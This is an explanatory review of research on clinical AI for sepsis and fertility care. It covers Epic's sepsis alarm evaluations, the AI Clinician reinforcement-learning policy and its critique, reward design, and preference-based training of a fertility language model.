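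| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning before sepsis criteria | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

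Comparing these figures with version 1's 0.63 does not show that the revision solved the problem, because the studies covered different patients. The Michigan studies of version 1 covered patients admitted to hospital, while Wong and colleagues also included people who came to the emergency department and went home. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all patients left within about five hours. Any reasonable model can rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia, and the more such easy comparisons a study contains, the higher the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, the Boston health system where Dutta and colleagues tested version 2, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department.

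The comparison on the same patients is fairer, and in it version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2 had an advantage, though, because Wong and colleagues used the definition of sepsis that Epic had trained version 2, but not version 1, to predict. The study also cannot show which of Epic's three changes helped most, since the sites adopted them all together.

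The improvement also persisted when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, leaving it between 0.80 and 0.90. This is the best evidence that version 2 relies much less on clinicians' suspicion than version 1 did.

Version 2's alerts could still have affected which patients counted as having sepsis, because clinicians at all four sites were seeing them. Suppose the model flags a dehydrated patient whose kidney function has worsened. The doctor is unsure, takes a culture and starts antibiotics to be safe. These count as suspected infection, so the patient now meets the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert is recorded as correct whether or not there was an infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results, but point out that the four sites recorded no more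 sepsis after the switch than before, and that staff had already been getting alerts from version 1. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 without showing clinicians its alerts, and found a similar AUROC and positive predictive value. The effect was therefore probably small.

The results are less impressive for the clinicians who receive the alerts. At Michigan, about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis with version 2, the same as in the 2021 study of version 1. Version 2 caught 60% of cases there, up from 33%, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. But the 60% excludes the 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria before the model's scores were considered usable. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count, a routine test, isn't back yet. If those patients are included, the model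 gave a usable warning in about 42% of cases.

Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours, compared with 4 to 8 to catch one that would begin at any time in the stay. Wong and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be more useful for putting patients on a watchlist than for prompting immediate treatment.

But counting over the whole stay also credits alerts that may have been right by luck. A quarter of the correct alerts in Oregon came more than 81 hours before the patient met the criteria. A patient flagged on Monday who develops sepsis on Thursday night may have caught the infection on Wednesday.

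Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined how much the counting method affects measured performance. They ran version 2 silently at three hospitals near Boston, without local training. When they took one score per stay, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. Taking one score per stay leaves out early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. It also favours the model because patients without sepsis go home sooner (after a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days) and so have less time to set off a false alarm. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether a recent high score had been followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

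Hospitals often deal with repeated alerts by muting them for a few hours. In the study by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour mute cut the number of alerts substantially without making them more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that the AUROC fell to 0.53 with the same mute, probably because a false alarm early in the stay suppressed a true one later. Local training might have improved these results. At the four retrained sites, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores when looking 12 hours ahead, though they calculated the AUROC differently.

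Because sites differ, a hospital can't use another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have missed well over 40% of its cases. Version 2 did worse at the two large referral centres, Michigan and Oregon, where patients are sicker and more of them develop sepsis late in their stay. Across nine hospitals, version 1 also did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems.

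### Three definitions of sepsis

Epic chose Sepsis-3 from several defensible definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores from the model, covering 198,494 encounters, with three common definitions: Sepsis-3; SEP-1, which the federal Medicare programme uses to judge hospitals' care; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally. The last two columns are for a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

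| Definition | Patients who met it | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model's AUROC is highest for SEP-1, a sepsis definition Epic did not train it on. Its positive predictive value is highest for Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition. A hospital could therefore honestly report that the model performs best on either definition, depending on the metric it chose.

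The warning time depends on when each definition counts sepsis as having begun. The median patient met the Adult Sepsis Event definition 1.7 hours after arriving, Sepsis-3 after 4.1 hours and SEP-1 after 5.8 hours. The same alert therefore appears to give more warning under a definition that patients meet later. An advertised lead time of four hours means little unless the buyer knows which definition was used.

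Dutta and colleagues also repeated the timing test that had exposed version 1's weakness. They report that version 2 lost no significant accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, this result is partly due to the definition. They dated the start of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so leaving out scores from after those orders removes very little. The first lactate order is a more informative cutoff because doctors often order lactate first. When they counted only scores from before that order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but a summary of positive predictive value across all thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the early scores were still useful.

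At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The positive predictive value stayed below 50% at every threshold, and the model had a positive net benefit only for clinicians willing to act on a low risk of sepsis. The score is therefore enough to justify a second look or a blood test, but not enough on its own to justify antibiotics.

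### When clinicians would have started treatment

Even perfect prediction of Sepsis-3 would not be enough if patients meet the definition too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions of patients, drawn from eight real sepsis cases, and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

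A likely reason is that the Sepsis-3 definition requires organ dysfunction, which clinicians give antibiotics to prevent. If so, a model that learns to predict when a patient will meet the definition is learning to predict the harm that treatment should have averted.

Version 2's median warning was about 2 hours at Emory and at the Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, 3.4 hours at Mass General Brigham and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth. All are shorter than seven hours, so if the survey is a fair guide, the typical correct alert at these hospitals came after most of the surveyed clinicians would have wanted treatment to begin. Only Michigan and Oregon had longer median warnings.

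The survey is a limited guide because it used only eight cases. All of them turned out to be sepsis, so it doesn't show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated just as early, and needless antibiotics also do harm. Someone reading a case description also has more time to think than a doctor with a full ward. In practice, many of the clinicians who wanted antibiotics seven hours sooner might have missed the signs, so an alert three hours before onset could still have helped them.

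Weissman and colleagues recommend predicting outcomes that match the decisions clinicians make at the bedside. That would be difficult for sepsis because the records show when doctors gave antibiotics but not when they should have. A model trained on the recorded times would copy the doctors, as version 1 did. Panels of clinicians could judge the right time for each past patient, but that would be slow and expensive for the hundreds of thousands of encounters that hospitals use for training.

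### Helping with the next test instead of the verdict

Another way to revise the alarm is to change its purpose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis alarm, and all six had come to ignore it.

The clinicians' main complaint was that the alert came too late. An emergency doctor said that anyone who relied on it would usually be three to four hours behind the staff's own diagnoses. It often went off just after a clinician had ordered sepsis treatment, which is how label leakage would look to a user. Hospital policy then required someone to respond to the alert and, if they took no action, to explain why. The clinicians also found it inaccurate. The same doctor already dealt with more than 20 interruptions an hour and treated the alerts as background noise.

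The six clinicians couldn't tell why one patient scored higher than another. Epic's software showed how much each factor contributed to the score, but this breakdown was so deep in the interface that only one of them knew about it. They also couldn't tell from the score what to do next, and one doctor said, "So I'm not really sure what its goal is."

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a more accurate score would not fix this last problem. They describe diagnosis in four stages, in which the doctor forms hypotheses, gathers data, tests the hypotheses and decides. The alarm offered help only with the decision, where doctors felt they needed it least and some felt it challenged their judgement. The doctors wanted help deciding which tests to order and when.

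The researchers therefore built a prototype called SepsisLab. It shows a patient's estimated risk so far and over the next four hours, with a shaded band for the uncertainty. It also lists up to five laboratory tests the patient has not had, ranked by how much each is expected to narrow the band. A doctor can click on a test to preview its effect before ordering it.

To estimate the uncertainty, the program fills in the missing test results with plausible values many times over and runs the prediction model each time. The spread of the resulting risks is the uncertainty, U. For each missing test i, the program then draws 500 possible results and works out how much spread would remain after each one. The average of these is Uᵢ, and the expected value of the test is

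U − Uᵢ.

Suppose the spread is 12 percentage points. If a lactate result would on average reduce it to 5 and a white blood cell count would reduce it to 9, lactate is worth 7 points and the cell count is worth 3, so lactate goes to the top of the list.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. With every laboratory result hidden, the prediction model had an AUROC of 0.79. When they revealed the 9.6% of results that the program chose, the AUROC rose to 0.89, compared with 0.90 when all the results were available.

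The researchers then showed the prototype to the same six clinicians in sessions of about half an hour, using records from ten past patients. All six liked the forecasts and the suggested tests, and some said it felt less like a competitor. They also worried about whether the predictions were reliable, and one warned against showing too much information at once. These first reactions are encouraging, but they came from clinicians whose complaints had shaped the design and who were not treating patients at the time. The researchers did not measure in these sessions whether SepsisLab led to better or faster diagnoses.

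The redesign also introduces a new proxy. The program ranks tests by how much they would reduce the model's uncertainty, which is not always how much they would help the doctor. If a doctor would give antibiotics at any risk above 50%, a test that narrows the estimate from "between 60% and 90%" to "about 75%" wouldn't change the decision. The ranking doesn't account for a test's cost, the extra blood it requires or the wait for a result, which is at least eight hours for some blood cultures. One doctor was still willing to order the suggested tests: "if you tell me, you (model) need these labs, you got it, buddy".

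## Rewarding survival: an AI that recommends sepsis treatment

An alarm can warn a doctor about sepsis, but the doctor still has to choose a treatment. Besides giving antibiotics, doctors have to keep up the patient's blood pressure, which sepsis can lower until the organs fail. They do this mainly with intravenous fluid, which fills the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The wrong dose of either can do harm, and doctors disagree about how to balance them. As recently as June 2026, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues described the best early approach as unknown (*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*).

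*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, a program that recommends a dose of each treatment every four hours. Its objective is the patient's survival, which seems much closer to what a doctor wants than next year's spending or a billing code. The program still had problems, partly because old records are weak evidence about which doses save lives, and partly because doctors want more than survival.

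### From old records to a dose

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the largest total reward over a series of decisions. A chess program can learn from millions of practice games, but a program can't be allowed to experiment on patients, so Komorowski and colleagues used records of what doctors had already done. They built the program on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units across the United States.

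The researchers cut each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Each step had 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 states, so a patient who got worse might move from state 212 to state 518. The researchers divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which gave 25 possible combinations.

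Next they counted what happened to patients in each state after each combination. If 100 patients in state 212 got a little fluid and no vasopressor, and 30 of them were in state 518 four hours later, the estimated chance of that move is 30%. The researchers left out moves they had seen fewer than five times.

The only reward came at the end of a patient's record: +100 if the patient was alive 90 days later, and −100 if not. Blood pressure, kidney function and days on a ventilator earned nothing in themselves. To choose a dose on the first day, the program has to work out how that dose affects an outcome months away. It does so with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of giving dose a in state s as

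Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × V(s′)].

The sum runs over every state s′ that the patient might be in next. T is the chance of moving there, and R is the reward for arriving, which is zero until the record ends. V is the value of the next state if the best treatment follows, and γ, set at 0.99, makes a reward worth 1% less for each step of delay. If a dose gives a patient a 70% chance of moving to a state worth 80 and a 30% chance of moving to one worth 20, the dose is worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61.

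A policy is a rule that assigns a dose to every state, and the program starts with a random one. It calculates the value of each dose in each state, switches each state to its highest-valued dose, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Each round carries the final reward of ±100 back to earlier decisions. The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%.

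### Grading doses that patients did not receive

An untried policy has no outcomes of its own. To estimate how patients would have done under it, Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives past patients more weight the more closely their treatment happened to match the policy, and then averages their outcomes. At each step, the method multiplies the patient's weight by

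(chance that the policy would give the dose the patient got) / (chance that the doctors would give it).

For this test, the researchers had the policy give its recommended dose 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 combinations. If doctors gave the recommended dose half the time and one alternative the other half, each step that matched the policy would multiply a patient's weight by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, while each mismatch would multiply it by about 0.0008. A patient with one mismatch would therefore count about 1/2,400 as much as one whose treatment matched throughout.

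Few patients received the recommended treatment at every step. Records averaged about 14 steps, so if treatment had a 50% chance of matching the recommendation at each step, only one patient in 16,384 would match at all of them. That is about five of the 79,073 admissions in the test data, and those five would largely decide the result. Complete matches were probably even rarer, since the fluid dose came close to the recommendation only about 36% of the time.

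The published estimates were 56.9 for the doctors' care and 84.5 for the AI policy, on a scale from −100 to 100. The AI's figure is suspiciously high. With the 1% discount per step, a survivor whose record lasts 14 to 18 steps contributes between 84 and 88 points. An average of 84.5 therefore implies that almost every patient who counted towards the estimate survived, although 16% of the patients in this database died in hospital. Adjusting two treatments seems very unlikely to prevent nearly all of those deaths. More likely, the estimate gave most of its weight to a small number of patients who did well.

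The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones, and rose the further doses were above or below them. But a patient who got far more vasopressor than the program recommended may have been sicker in ways that the 48 variables missed. The analysis also averaged the dose gap over the whole stay, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match, as the researchers later pointed out.

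### The critique and the reply

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) starts with an odd result in the original paper. Komorowski's team had built 500 versions of the model and, for comparison, scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. In most versions, this policy scored higher than the doctors' actual care.

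Jeter and colleagues blamed the estimation method. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score. It barely lowers the score of a policy that recommends something different, because the method then gives that patient almost no weight. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases.

The original team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that the method scores the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy could not be benefiting in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This explains the odd result, but it also means that the method compares policies on different groups of patients. The reply doesn't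 establish that the patients used to score the AI policy were as sick as the rest.

The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted some credit for short-term results such as keeping blood pressure up, since that is what the two treatments directly do. Without it, they argued, the program cannot learn how a dose relates to blood pressure. The four-hour steps make this harder, because a patient's pressure might collapse and then recover on a vasopressor within one step. The average for that step could look normal, so the record would seem to show a doctor giving a vasopressor to someone who didn't need it.

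Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse but defended the reward. Randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between higher and lower blood pressure targets in sepsis, and there was evidence that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. Experienced doctors warn juniors against "making the numbers look good". This is a strong argument against making blood pressure the goal, but a weaker one against using it as a clue, because a program that gets one number per patient, 90 days later, has very little to learn from.

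Jeter's team also rebuilt the system, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They published the record of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version recommended no treatment. The original team objected that this was a single case from a different model. The patient's doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with little extra vasopressor, which suggests they had a reason that the data did not record. The case shows that a high-scoring policy can contain this kind of failure, but one patient can't show how often it happens.

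As a safeguard, the original team had limited the program to treatments that doctors gave fairly often, which rules out bizarre doses. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended combination. But in the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had received it, and the effects of rarely used treatments are the hardest to estimate. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the program was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on live patients.

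### When the reward changes the dose

Even if the effects of each dose are fully known, someone has to decide what counts as a good result. Suppose a doctor is choosing between three vasopressor doses, and a higher dose saves slightly more lives but leaves more patients with lasting organ damage. The table uses invented figures to show the average reward for each dose, starting with the AI Clinician's +100 for survival and −100 for death, then subtracting a penalty for each case of organ damage.

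| Dose | Chance of survival | Chance of organ damage | Survival only | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78% | 6% | 56 | 54.8 | **48.8** |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 60 | **58** | 48 |
| High | 81% | 25% | **62** | 57 | 32 |

The facts about the drug are the same in every column, but the highest-scoring dose differs with each reward. It switches from high to medium when the penalty for organ damage reaches about 13 points. Death scores 200 points lower than survival, so anyone who thinks organ damage is more than a fifteenth as bad as death should prefer the medium dose to the high one. A survival-only reward sets that fraction at zero, which few patients would choose.

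Recent systems do include such penalties, and their weights can have surprising consequences. The reward in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with smaller penalties when organ function or lactate gets worse. It also subtracts 10 points for breaking a sepsis guideline, to discourage implausible treatments. Ignoring the smaller penalties, one breach counts as much as a drop of about 33 percentage points in the chance of survival. If standard treatment already saves more than two-thirds of patients like this one, a treatment that breaks a guideline can never score higher, even if it saves everybody. For a patient with a 10% chance of living, however, a breach that raises the chance to 45% does score higher. The penalty therefore almost bans breaches for patients who are likely to live,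 but allows them for patients who are likely to die if the gain in survival is large enough. A doctor might defend that arrangement, but it isn't obvious from the size of the penalty.

Designers also disagree about what the reward should measure. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, because doctors can interpret it and it gives feedback throughout treatment. Komorowski's team distrusted this kind of short-term measure. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that choosing the reward is now the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in medicine, which has no natural equivalent of winning a game.

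*medR* (2026) cites evidence that small changes in the weights can change the resulting policy profoundly. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, takes this as a sign that the goal itself is unsettled. If two reasonable sets of weights lead to different treatment recommendations, Zhao argues, the researchers have found a "specification problem" that picking the higher-scoring policy does not solve. Zhao wants researchers to report how much the policy changes with the reward as a main result. Zhao also advises against expressing firm clinical prohibitions only as large penalties, because a program can still break one when the expected reward outweighs the penalty, as in the case of the patient with a 10% chance.

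Clinical trials suggest that doctors aim for more than survival. *Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock*, a trial at 86 centres in 19 countries, judged treatment by a ranked combination of deaths, time on life support and length of hospital stay. *Effects of an early restrictive versus liberal fluid strategy* (2026) looked at how well survivors functioned in the long term. A reward based only on 90-day survival would miss most of these outcomes.

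### What clinicians did with the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records from the same Boston hospital and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. On a video call, each clinician thought aloud while working through four real past cases, choosing whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the fluid and the vasopressor. The first case came without advice, the second with a written recommendation, the third with a recommendation and a chart of the variables behind it, and the fourth with a recommendation and a chart comparing five possible treatments. The researchers picked moments when the program's advice differed from what most doctors had done.

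Seeing the program's advice had little effect on how often clinicians agreed with it. They matched the program on both treatments about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they didn't. Clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it came with an explanation, but they didn't follow it more often. Advice did seem to move them away from the usual choice, since they agreed with the majority of senior doctors 50% of the time with it and 63% without it, although the study was too small to rule out chance. When clinicians who saw advice departed from the majority, only six of their 36 decisions matched the program completely.

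The recordings help to explain this. The researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups:

- Seven ignored the advice in every case, usually because they were already confident. Some still came away less sure of themselves.
- Twelve negotiated with it. They might accept the vasopressor but not the fluid, change the amount, or give fluid first and wait a couple of hours before deciding on the vasopressor.
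- Three considered it as a whole and either took it or left it, mostly taking it when they were unsure.
- Two trusted it enough to accept at least part of it every time.

Much of the negotiation arose because the program's options did not match real practice. The researchers had set the dose levels by dividing up past doses, and because most four-hour steps involved little fluid, one level was 75 ml over four hours. A clinician compared it to "sprinkling water on her". Several would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours, since they would normally give some fluid and check the response within an hour or two. Eight expected the program to follow the guidelines, which call for fluid first, and lost confidence when it recommended vasopressors straight away. That expectation is a problem for a program meant to find better treatments than the usual ones.

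Clinicians wanted the program for narrower jobs. One who agreed with the overall plan was glad to let it set the exact amount of fluid, which left "one less decision" to make. Others liked seeing how similar patients had done on different treatments. Eleven said they would next gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. The program had no access to such tests and could not recommend them. Epic's alarm similarly gave doctors a conclusion when they wanted help choosing the next test. Several clinicians said they would trust the program only after good evidence that it improved outcomes, and some asked for a randomised trial.

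A larger experiment from the same group suggests that advice can help even when it is poor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a newer model that looks up the 100 most similar past situations and recommends the treatment with the fewest deaths. On 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in complicated cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

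The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians difficult cases for which five experts had rated every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. When they saw the model's single recommendation, they did so 56.3% of the time, although following it every time would have achieved only 31.8%. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, and these choices were much better than those further away. One participant said the advice felt like having somebody watching, which led to more thought about the patient.

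The improvement over physicians without advice could be chance (p = 0.077), and the experiment measured expert ratings rather than patient outcomes. But it shows that a retrospective score reveals little about how a tool performs in use. The model looked better than doctors on old records but worse on hard cases, and physicians who used it did better on those cases than the model did alone. Counting how often they accepted its advice would not have shown this, because much of the benefit came from changing the advice.

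### Learning the goal from what doctors do

If designers can't agree on the weights, they could try to infer them from doctors' choices. This is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best actions, while the inverse method starts with recorded actions and looks for a reward that would make them sensible. One common version assumes that doctors choose better treatments more often, but not always:

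P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)).

The program then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In the three-dose example, doctors who usually choose the medium dose must be setting the penalty for organ damage between about 13 and 100. They don't have to state a number, which many would struggle to do.

The method has an advantage over copying doctors. If doctors share a sensible goal but sometimes make mistakes because they are tired or rushed, the mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of cases. A program that pursues the inferred goal could then do better than the doctors it learned from.

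Mistakes that doctors share do not cancel out. Suppose they usually choose the low dose because they wrongly believe that the medium dose saves no more lives. A program designed on the assumption that they know the true survival rates will infer that they set the penalty for organ damage above 100, making it more than half as bad as death, though they never held that view. Their choices would look the same whether they had an unusual goal or a false belief, so more records of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer. A shortage of drugs or a hospital rule could cause the same error.

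A program that learns from clinicians' decisions may copy their mistakes, and this risk is serious in sepsis. In the 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians without advice missed the top-rated treatments more than half the time, and they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case. Some of the clinicians in the 2023 study thought their colleagues gave too much fluid. A program that learned from those colleagues would treat fluid as good in itself. One clinician was "highly suspect of what other people do", but suggested validating a program by how closely it matched that clinician's own decisions. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) raises a related doubt about reinforcement learning in general, that a policy that appears to beat doctors on old data may be a complicated imitation of their flawed practice.

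*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead learns a reward from the notes that clinicians write about their patients. The resulting policy recommended less intensive treatment than policies trained on outcome-based rewards, with comparable estimated mortality. That may be closer to what many doctors want. But notes reflect clinicians' beliefs as well as their goals, so a doctor who wrongly thinks a treatment is working will write that the patient is responding well. Zhao points out that someone must still choose whose values to follow when a reward is learned from language or preferences.

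### Towards a test on patients

Some researchers have moved to smaller decisions. The OVISS study examined when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already on norepinephrine, the usual first one. Its model did not adjust doses. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, it included 14,453 patients, 3,608 of whom were used to train the model. A yes-or-no choice leaves more past patients per option to learn from than 25 combinations do. Lesnick reports that patients whose care agreed with the model were less likely to die in hospital, but this is again an association in old records. Doctors' choices may have matched the model's more often in patients who were going to do well anyway.

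The AI Clinician has moved from old records to current patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it in shadow mode in two UK hospital trusts and then show its recommendations to clinicians. A later registration, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes it running in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. The display stage was planned to test whether clinicians accept the tool and whether it works technically, in preparation for later trials, not whether patients live longer. Zhao finds that medical reinforcement learning as a whole has likewise produced many policies but little evidence from using them.

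A trial that measures survival would have to be very large. If 16% of patients die under usual care and the advice reduces this to 15%, the trial would need, by a conventional calculation, about 20,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If doctors adopt only parts of the advice and half of the benefit reaches patients, it would need about four times as many.

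## Teaching a model from clinicians' preferences and overrides

A program that infers doctors' goals from old records has data on what they did, but not on what they thought of the alternatives. Developers can collect those opinions by showing doctors two answers and recording which they prefer. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Experts compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. The review says the amount of feedback this requires from radiologists has held back its use in their field. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that need less extra work from clinicians, such as treating the patient's chart as the preferred answer or learning from the advice that clinicians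 override.

### Four ways to adapt one model

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of adapting a language model to fertility care, using 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The model had to identify the type of infertility and its likely cause from a patient's age, weight, hormone levels, ultrasound report and history. It then had to choose one of 11 treatments and one of 12 drug regimens for stimulating the ovaries, set the starting dose, and explain its reasoning.

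In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. The decisions in these examples came from the patients' charts. ChatGPT-4o wrote the explanations, guided by six cases that two specialists had prepared, because writing thousands by hand would have cost too much. The other three methods started from this fine-tuned model.

Direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of answers, one preferred (w) and one rejected (l). Training tries to make this number, the loss, as small as possible:

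loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(w)/P₀(w)) − log(P(l)/P₀(l))])

P is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.3 here, controls how much a given change in probability counts.

Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a probability of 10% and the rejected one 20%. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer to 20% and cuts the rejected one to 10%, the bracket becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.51. But the loss falls by the same amount if the preferred answer drops to 5% and the rejected one to 2.5%, because the formula measures only how one has changed relative to the other. In that case, the probability of all other answers rises from 70% to 92.5%.

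Something like this may have happened when Liu and colleagues trained their model for longer. It chose the charted treatment for 75% of test patients after one pass through the pairs, but for 12% after two.

In these pairs, the researchers counted the charted answer as preferred and the fine-tuned model's own answer as rejected, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Despite the method's name, no doctor compared the answers. The researchers deliberately included 300 cases in which the model had already chosen the right treatment and regimen. Those pairs could teach it little about choosing treatments or regimens, but they did teach it to prefer ChatGPT's wording to its own.

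Group relative policy optimisation needs no pairs. The model writes several answers for the same patient, five in this study, and a formula scores each one. A correct treatment and a correct regimen each added 0.3 to the score, and a correct infertility type added 0.2. A dose within 25 units of the charted one added 0.2, and one within 50 units added 0.1. The quality of the explanation did not affect the score. If the five answers score 1.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, the average is 0.7, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely.

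The fourth method, in-context learning, leaves the model unchanged and adds guidance to the prompt. The researchers turned doctors' flowcharts into written rules and told the model to use them only if it was unsure. Language models estimate their own uncertainty poorly, so this was a weak test of in-context learning.

| Method | Treatment matches chart | Regimen matches chart | Average accuracy, including infertility type | Average dose error |
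|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.8% | 63.7% | 76.7% | 43.9 units |
| Direct preference optimisation | 75.0% | 60.9% | 76.0% | 45.1 units |
| Group relative policy optimisation | 76.5% | 62.4% | 77.1% | 44.9 units |
| Guidance in the prompt | 74.8% | 59.4% | 75.0% | 48.4 units |

Group relative policy optimisation had the highest average, but its lead over plain fine-tuning was less than half a percentage point. It matched the charted treatment for about 22 more of the 821 test patients than plain fine-tuning did, and the charted regimen for about 11 fewer. The difference in treatment matches could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they made.

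The gain came mostly from the most common treatment, standard IVF. Of 483 patients charted for it, the reward-trained model identified 443 and the fine-tuned model 418. Of 96 charted for standard ICSI, in which an embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg, the reward-trained model identified 52 and the fine-tuned model 61. Doctors choose ICSI largely based on semen tests, which these records contained only as free text. The reward counted every match equally, so a model that was poor at recognising ICSI cases could score well by recommending IVF more often.

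### What the two doctors preferred

Two fertility specialists then reviewed 100 cases, each with three unlabelled answers. One came from the fine-tuned model and one from the reward-trained model. The third was the plan in the patient's chart, with an explanation that ChatGPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited. The reviewers chose the fine-tuned model's answer as best 51.2% of the time, the reward-trained model's 26.2% and the charted plan 22.6%.

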